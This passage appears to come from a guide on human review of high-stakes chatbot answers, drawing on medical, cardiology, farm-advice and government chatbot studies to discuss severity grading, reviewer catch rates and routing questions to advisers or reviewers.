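Before reopening the topic, the operator should run the probes again and have people grade the repaired chatbot's answers to recent real questions, without sending those answers to users. Fifty good answers would be too few to justify reopening. When the topic reopens, its CUSUM total restarts at zero.

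## Human review of high-stakes answers

A detector's score shows how likely an answer is to be wrong, but not what the error would do to a user who relied on it. An operator needs both pieces of information to decide which answers a person should read, and whether that person should read them before the user does.

### What makes an answer high-stakes

The stakes of an answer are the harm that would follow if it were wrong and the user acted on it. They depend on four things:

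- severity: how much the user could lose
- reversibility: whether anyone can undo the harm afterwards
- time pressure: how soon the user will act
- ability to check: whether the user could realistically notice the error

| Wrong answer | Severity | Reversibility | Time before the user acts | Ability to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the right dose of insecticide | Lost crop, possible poisoning | None | Hours | Poor |
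| A grant deadline two months late | Lost grant | Little, once the deadline passes | Weeks | Good, if the user opens the page |
| "You do not need to give back your winter fuel payment" | Unexpected tax bill | Partial | Months | Poor, unless the user knows that all income counts |
| Wrong library opening hours | Wasted trip | Not needed | Hours | Good |

A correction sent a week later could still save a grant application but come too late for a crop. How quickly a person has to step in therefore depends on how long a correction would still help, as well as on how severe the harm could be.

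The hypothetical service's definition of a serious error already requires a threat to money, health, rights or a deadline, so a workable rule is to call an answer high-stakes if a serious error is plausible and at least one of the other three factors makes the harm hard to prevent or undo. The operator can usually judge this from the question, before the model answers.

### Two severity scales

In *HalluDetect*'s detector for a consumer-law chatbot in India, one model call lists possible hallucinations and a second grades the severity of each from 1 to 5. The software discards any graded below 4.

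| Grade | Examples from the grading instructions |
|---|---|
| 1 | Wording that leaves the meaning intact |
| 2 | A wrong term that does not really misguide the user |
| 3 | An incomplete legal explanation that points in the right direction |
| 4 | A partly wrong procedure, or a wrong but plausible compensation limit |
| 5 | An invented law or authority, or contact details missing from the sources |

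In *HalluDetect*'s worked example, a user asks about consumer courts in the Indian state of Tripura. The chatbot names a state commission, gives two phone numbers and offers further help, none of which is in the retrieved documents. The phone numbers score 5, the commission 4 and the offer of help 1, so the filter drops only the offer.

The filter removes polite remarks well, but it doesn't reliably identify harmful answers. An incomplete explanation gets a 3 and is filtered out, even if it omits the exception that applies to the user. A phone number that isn't in the sources gets a 5, even if it is correct. The detector's evaluators were told to ignore the grades, so its published precision and recall don't measure how well the model grades severity.

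A medical study asks about the effect on the reader instead. For each section of a chatbot's response, Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had doctors choose one of four verdicts:

- it contains incorrect information that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding
- it contains incorrect information, but too minor to matter
- it contains no incorrect information
- the doctor can't judge it without more research

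A correct phone number would not count as an error here, even if it were missing from the sources. The question is closer to what an advisory service needs, but it does not cover how soon the patient will act or whether anyone could undo the harm. The last option is also worth copying because it stops reviewers from guessing.

### What adjudication changed

To study what happens when reviewers disagree, Cecil and Freedman collected 541 chatbot responses to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, including 140 from a model they had prompted to insert an error. Twenty first-pass annotators (medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers) checked the responses section by section. GPT-5 then checked the same sections as an LLM judge.

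The researchers sent 834 sections to adjudicators, who made the final decisions. The annotators had disagreed with one another on 402 of them, and only GPT-5 had reported an error in 389. General practitioners and trained fact-checkers ruled on the sections separately. Each doctor first gave a verdict alone, then read the comments from the annotators and GPT-5, and could change a verdict of "no error" or "can't judge".

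| Doctor's first verdict | Share of verdicts | After reading the comments |
|---|---|---|
| Error that would hinder the patient | 35% | No second verdict |
| Minor error | 30% | No second verdict |
| Can't judge without research | 12% | Almost all became errors, two-thirds of them major |
| No error | 22% | More than a third became errors, mostly minor |

The share of verdicts that reported an error rose from 65% to 85%. The higher figure is weaker evidence, because the doctors had to assume the comments were correct when answering the second question. But even the first verdicts show that the annotators missed or disagreed about many errors that could hinder a patient.

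Adjudication also made the LLM judge, GPT-5, look far more precise. Where the first-pass annotators all agreed, they had marked only six sections as wrong. GPT-5's precision was 2% against those labels, so an operator would probably have rejected it, but 90% against labels that included the doctors' rulings. This comparison favours GPT-5 because the doctors ruled on the sections it had flagged, but fresh runs of the same judge still had a precision of about 82%.

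The adjudicators often disagreed too. When two doctors ruled on the same section, they reached different verdicts on 22 of 114. Pairs of fact-checkers differed on 66 of 203. The researchers left these sections out of their reference labels. A live service can't set disputed cases aside, because the user is waiting for an answer or already has one. A cautious operator would act on the more serious verdict until a senior reviewer decides.

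### Three places for a human reviewer

| Placement | What it prevents | What it costs | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Harm to the first user | A delay, including for good answers | Severe harm that is hard to undo |
| After release, with a correction | Harm that has not happened yet, or that someone can undo | No delay, but the operator has to reach the user | Reversible errors, or distant deadlines |
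| Referral of the whole question | Errors in an answer the chatbot never writes | A longer conversation with a trained adviser | Emergencies, and questions that depend on personal facts |

Reviewing answers before release works only if the user can wait. A pensioner asking about next year's tax may not mind waiting an hour, but someone who has swallowed the wrong tablet can't wait for a reviewer. The operator also needs a plan for nights and weekends, such as showing the official page straight away and sending the reviewed answer in the morning.

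A correction helps only if the user reads it in time. Suppose reviewers find errors in answers already sent to 100 users. If 30 of them have already done something they can't undo, and 40% of the other 70 never open the correction, it helps 42 people. An anonymous web chat can't send corrections unless it has asked users for contact details. The correction should begin with what has changed, such as "The deadline is 31 March, not 31 May", because users who see only a revised answer may not spot the difference.

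#### KrishokTech's referral rule

Farm advice is a natural case for referral because the same service handles both harmless questions and ones about poisons. *KrishokTech* (Reza, Maria and colleagues, 2026) describes a Bengali advisory system that decides whether to refer a question before it searches for guidance or calls the model that writes answers.

Software first converts colloquial spellings and Bengali typed in Latin letters into standard terms, then compares the question with a list of high-risk patterns. Questions about dangerous farm chemicals go to the Krishi Call Centre on 16123, and questions about poisoning or self-harm go to the national emergency number, 999. A farmer who asks how to apply the weedkiller paraquat sees a safety notice and a one-tap link to the call centre instead of an answer written by the model.

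When a fact is missing, the system asks the farmer for it rather than taking up a reviewer's time. If a farmer asks which pesticide to use without naming a crop, the system asks for the crop. If the farmer's photograph shows rice but the question is about potatoes, it withholds chemical advice until the farmer chooses one.

In a test on 85 high-risk requests written in colloquial, indirect or Latin-script wording, the referral rule caught all 85 with the spelling conversion and only one without it. It referred none of 15 harmless questions, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-referral rate as high as 18%.

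A list of patterns can't cover every phrasing. In another test, the researchers sent 280 hostile requests to a model that had safety instructions, and 30 led to an unsafe response. The referral rule would have stopped 17 of the 30. The other 13 would have reached the farmer unless a later check caught them.

The system doesn't transfer the conversation to a person, so the farmer has to call the call centre. Reza and colleagues didn't measure how many farmers would call or how the calls would affect the centre's workload. An operator that refers questions should count how many users reach a person, since those who give up may act without advice.

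### Does telling users to check count as review?

The British government's transparency record for GOV.UK Chat covers the four-week app pilot, not the later public launch. In the field headed "Human review", the Government Digital Service (GDS) wrote that users see which pages informed an answer and that the service encourages them to check those pages. Under appeals, the record states that the tool neither makes decisions nor assists with them. GDS staff also evaluated answers by hand, but only users were expected to check a particular answer before anyone relied on it.

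There is a reasonable case for having users check answers themselves through links to the guidance. The chatbot explains published guidance and doesn't award or refuse a benefit, so it makes no official decision for a second official to approve. Users also know things that a reviewer would have to ask about, such as their other income or whether they have lived in a house. They can open a link in seconds at any hour, and no public body could employ enough experts to read every answer first.

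One argument against relying on users to check answers is that they rarely know enough to notice a missing exception. Following the link won't help them if the search found the wrong page, because the answer may match that page perfectly. In the medical study, even professionals who were paid to look for errors missed most of them.

If users are left to check answers themselves, the operator has no record of the errors they notice but don't report. Reviewers' verdicts show the operator how often answers are wrong. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal didn't expect customers to double-check information on the airline's website, although its ruling doesn't define human review for governments.

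Advising users to check an answer is a useful safeguard when they can verify it easily, as with opening hours, but it shouldn't count as review of a high-stakes answer. Review requires someone other than the user who can find errors and must record a verdict. An operator that relies on users' checks could at least log how often they open the links in its answers, which gives an upper limit on how often they check the linked pages.

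### Choosing what to review when time is short

In the hypothetical service, reviewing 725 flags at five minutes each takes about 60 hours a day, which would occupy ten people who each review for six hours. Five minutes may be too low an estimate, because some answers need research. In the medical study, the doctors wanted more research on 12% of verdicts. If the same share of flags took 30 minutes each, the total would rise to about 97 hours a day.

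Reviewers following the cost rule start with the answers that have the highest expected harm. A second judge can improve the estimate of which answers are wrong, because if two judges disagree about a claim, at least one of them has made a mistake.

#### The cardiology guideline study

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) measured how informative such disagreements are. They prepared 160 questions on four European Society of Cardiology guidelines: 100 described patients from published case reports, and 60 asked about specific facts. A hospital doctor approved all the questions.

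1. GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory, in six or seven sentences.
2. GPT-4.1-mini, the checker, split the answer into claims and compared each general claim about the guidelines with five retrieved passages.
3. GPT-5.4 rewrote any claim that the checker had rejected, and the checker tried again, up to three times.

The researchers ran the process three times with each of four search set-ups, for a total of 1,920 runs. They audited all 606 of the checker's first-round rejections by hand. Only 284 (47%) of the rejected claims were real errors. Another 235 agreed with the guideline, and the remaining 87 matched another source or a different version of the guidelines.

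A single run caught 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct errors that the doctor confirmed, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Masimov and colleagues recommend three runs where missing an error matters. However, each run seems to have started with a new answer, so a run may have missed an error because GPT-5.4 didn't make it that time. The result shows that errors vary between runs, but it is weaker evidence that checking one answer three times would double the number of errors found.

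The second judge worked differently, because it read the same claims and the same passages as the checker. GPT-5.4 played this role and ran once. Among 300 claims that the checker had accepted, it disputed 11. The doctor then reviewed all 11 and a random 89 of the others, without seeing either model's verdict:

| Claims the checker accepted | Reviewed | Wrong | Error rate | 95% confidence interval |
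|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second judge agreed | 89 | 2 | 2.2% | 0.6% to 7.8% |
| Second judge disputed | 11 | 3 | 27.3% | 9.7% to 56.6% |

The disputed claims were wrong over twelve times as often as the random ones. With five errors in total, the true ratio could be much smaller or larger, but the two intervals don't overlap. Sending disputed claims to a person is therefore a sensible use of reviewers' limited time.

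Reviewers can't check only the disputed claims. At an error rate of 2.2%, the 289 undisputed claims would contain six or seven errors. A reviewer who read only the 11 disputed claims would read less than 4% of all claims and find about a third of the errors. The rest would go unnoticed without a random audit.

Most of the 59 confirmed errors were small departures from the guidelines:

| Type of error | Number |
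|---|---|
| Numeric threshold, such as a wrong cut-off or dose | 25 |
| Strength or logic, such as "is recommended" for "should be considered" | 14 |
| Wrong class of recommendation or level of evidence | 8 |
| Right statement, wrong group of patients | 6 |
| Guideline cited for something it does not contain | 6 |

The first three types make up 80% of the errors. The doctor found the same pattern in the accepted claims. Two answers gave 175 beats per minute as the threshold for a type of fast heart rhythm, instead of the guideline's 170. Another upgraded a Class IIa recommendation, which doctors should consider, to Class I, which they should generally follow. A reviewer who checks only whether an answer makes sense won't catch a 175 that should be 170. In a tax service, similar errors would be a wrong income limit, or "must" in place of "may".

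Automatic rewriting removed many errors but also created some. Of the 49 real errors still marked as rejected in the final answers, 17 came from the rewriting. Typically, the checker rejected a correct claim and the model changed it into a false one. Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but that figure counts only errors the checker was still rejecting. They also estimate that 452 of the 14,274 claims the checker accepted were wrong, with an interval from 95 to 963. Even the low end is higher than 49, so the 1.7% probably leaves out most of the remaining errors.

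One doctor, who also co-wrote the paper, supplied all the expert verdicts. The second judge was the same model that wrote the answers, so it may have missed its own errors. Because the model answered without retrieved documents, the study is a poor guide to how often a RAG chatbot errs. Its finding that disagreement between judges predicts error is more useful to an operator.

### Does the reviewer catch the error?

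Human review depends on the reviewer recognising wrong answers. In the medical study, first-pass annotators found on average only 21% of the errors recorded in the reference labels that included the doctors' rulings. The AI researchers found 37%, the students 22% and the medical professionals 12%. The groups read different sections, so the ranking is uncertain, but every group missed most of the errors.

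Reviewers of flagged answers would probably do better than these figures suggest, because a flag at least gives them a reason to be suspicious. The annotators read long responses with nothing to show where an error might be. They also had instructions to expect mostly accurate text and not to verify citations, while the adjudicators could count a false citation as an error.

The annotators' overall impressions were also unreliable. Most responses with three or more sections that received the highest possible accuracy rating contained at least one section later judged wrong. A reviewer who can only approve an answer as a whole is likely to make the same mistake.

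Over-reliance, which means accepting an automated result without checking it properly, makes this worse. A reviewer may approve a fluent draft because it looks finished, or reject a good one because the detector flagged it. The hypothetical detector has a precision of 33%, so reviewers also learn that most flags are false alarms and may start to approve flagged answers too quickly.

#### Assuming that review works

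Some published evaluations assume a success rate for human review without measuring it. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audit questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. A system's answer stood if its stated confidence was above a threshold, and otherwise the case was counted as sent to a clinician. No clinician reviewed these cases, and the researchers assumed that 90% of them would end with the right answer.

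Researchers set a target of 76% of all cases correct. They used half of the cases to choose each system's threshold for sending a case to a clinician, and the other half to test it. A system passed if the lower end of its confidence interval met the target. Fifteen of the 16 systems passed, although one did so only by sending every case to a clinician.

The paper also gives the lowest review success rate at which each system would still pass. Those figures show what would happen if review succeeded 80% of the time and the thresholds stayed the same:

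| System | Cases sent for review | Review success needed | Passes at 90% | Passes at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21.3% | 66.1% | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.6% | 67.7% | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 80.5% | Yes | No |
| MiniMax-M3 | 33.9% | 85.1% | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 41.6% | 89.0% | Yes | No |

If the success rate of human review fell by ten points, 12 of the 15 would still pass. GPT-5.6-Luna's estimated accuracy would fall from 79.6% to about 75.4%, because people handle 41.6% of its cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without review (72.8% and 72.5%), but Sonnet's confidence predicted its mistakes better, so it needed less review and could pass with worse reviewers.

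Chatrath and colleagues point out that the assumed accuracy of reviewers also limits the accuracy of the whole system. If reviewers are right 90% of the time and the unreviewed answers are less accurate than that, no review threshold can raise overall accuracy above 90%.

The same calculation gives a worse result for the hypothetical service, where 485 of the 725 flagged answers (67%) are good before review. If only 67% were right after review, the 60 hours of work would have produced no net improvement. A reviewer will seldom turn a good answer into a seriously wrong one, but a hurried "correction" can, as the automatic rewriting did in the cardiology study. An operator should therefore measure both the share of errors that reviewers catch and the share of good answers that they spoil.

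### Helping reviewers find errors

#### Highlighted segments

The closest evidence on whether highlighting suspect words helps reviewers comes from the medical study, in which the doctors reported many more errors after reading comments on the text. Some of those changes were probably improvements, but Cecil and Freedman warn that a persuasive comment can mislead when it is wrong. Highlights may also draw attention away from errors the detector missed in the rest of the answer.

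Using the same order as the doctors' task can limit both problems. The reviewer reads the answer and records a verdict, then sees the highlights and can revise the verdict. Comparing the verdicts from before and after shows how often the highlights change a reviewer's mind, and a senior reviewer can check whether the changes were right.

#### Sources alongside the answer

The AI researchers and students in the medical study had to find at least one source for each response, but the medical professionals didn't have to. The professionals may have found the fewest errors because they could rely on memory. The study wasn't designed to compare the groups, so this evidence is only suggestive.

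The cardiology errors are a stronger practical reason to show reviewers the source beside the answer. Nobody can reliably spot from memory a threshold that is off by five, but the error is obvious when the two numbers are side by side. The review screen should pair each amount, date and "must" or "may" in the answer with the matching line in the source. Reviewers also need to be able to search the whole collection, in case the passage on the screen is the wrong one.

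#### Planted test errors

An operator can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by occasionally adding answers with known errors to their queue. If they catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 66% to 90%. The software has to remove the planted answers after the review so that none reaches a user.

The operator should create the planted errors by hand or by a fixed rule. Cecil and Freedman's model was supposed to insert errors, but in 35 sections where one should have appeared, neither the annotators nor GPT-5 reported any. Either both missed those errors or the model never inserted them. Reza and colleagues avoided this doubt when testing an automated check on pesticide doses by inserting 118 wrong doses into answers they had already verified. The check caught 114. A reviewer could take the same test. It covers only the kinds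 of error that someone thought to plant, so the operator should base them on mistakes from its own audits.

#### Second readers

If two readers each catch 21% of errors independently, together they catch about 38%. Real readers tend to miss the same difficult errors, so the gain will usually be smaller. A second reader also doubles the cost of review, so adding one makes most sense for answers that could injure someone or cause an irreversible loss.

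An LLM judge is a cheaper second reader. In new runs, GPT-5 found about 67% of the errors in the labels based on the doctors' rulings, far more than a single annotator, though it missed some that people had caught. But two models can make the same mistake. In the cardiology study, the second judge also rejected 113 of the 235 claims that the checker had wrongly rejected, so a person should make the final decision when an automated second reader objects.

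### A routing policy for the hypothetical service

Suppose the service has ten reviewers, who together provide 60 hours of review a day. Reading every flagged answer would leave no time for the random audit. The service can instead route questions by stakes, using the three topics from the earlier audit. The figures below rest on the invented error rates of 8%, 3% and 1%, and on the assumption that the detector works equally well on each topic.

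| Route | Which questions | Number a day | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral to an adviser | Eligibility questions with a deadline in the next two days, or a risk to health or housing | 60, at 15 minutes each | 15 hours |
| Review before release | All other flagged answers about eligibility and deadlines | 213 | 18 hours |
| Review after release, with a correction | Flagged answers about forms and payments, highest scores first | 120 of 218 | 10 hours |
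| Automatic replacement with a link to the official page | Flagged answers about offices and opening hours | 288 | None |
| Random audit | Any answer, flagged or not | 200 | 17 hours |

As in KrishokTech, the referral rule runs before the model writes anything. A reviewer checks answers about eligibility before users see them, because an error can make someone permanently lose a benefit. Users get most answers about forms and payments immediately, because they can usually amend a form after a correction. Nobody reviews flagged answers about opening hours, because a link to the right page is as useful as a reviewed answer and arrives immediately.

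Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the errors they read, and half of the corrections arrive in time to help. The policy then has this effect on the day's 300 serious errors:

| Route | Serious errors it reaches | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | 5 | 5, if the advisers are right |
| Review before release | 124 | 99 |
| Review after release | 40 | 16 |
| Automatic replacement | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 209 | 160 |

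Reviewing all 725 flags before release would prevent 192 errors, compared with 160 under the routing policy. But people would have to wait for a reviewer to confirm a library's opening hours, and urgent cases would wait in the same queue. Of the 160 errors the routing policy prevents, 104 concern eligibility and deadlines, where the harm is greatest.

The reviewers' catch rate is the least certain number in the policy, so the operator should measure it by planting about 50 test errors a month in the eligibility queue. If reviewers catch 60% of errors instead of 80%, review before release stops about 75 errors a day instead of 99. The operator could then stop reviewing forms and payments and use those ten hours to review 120 eligibility answers a second time, starting with the ones on which two judges disagree.
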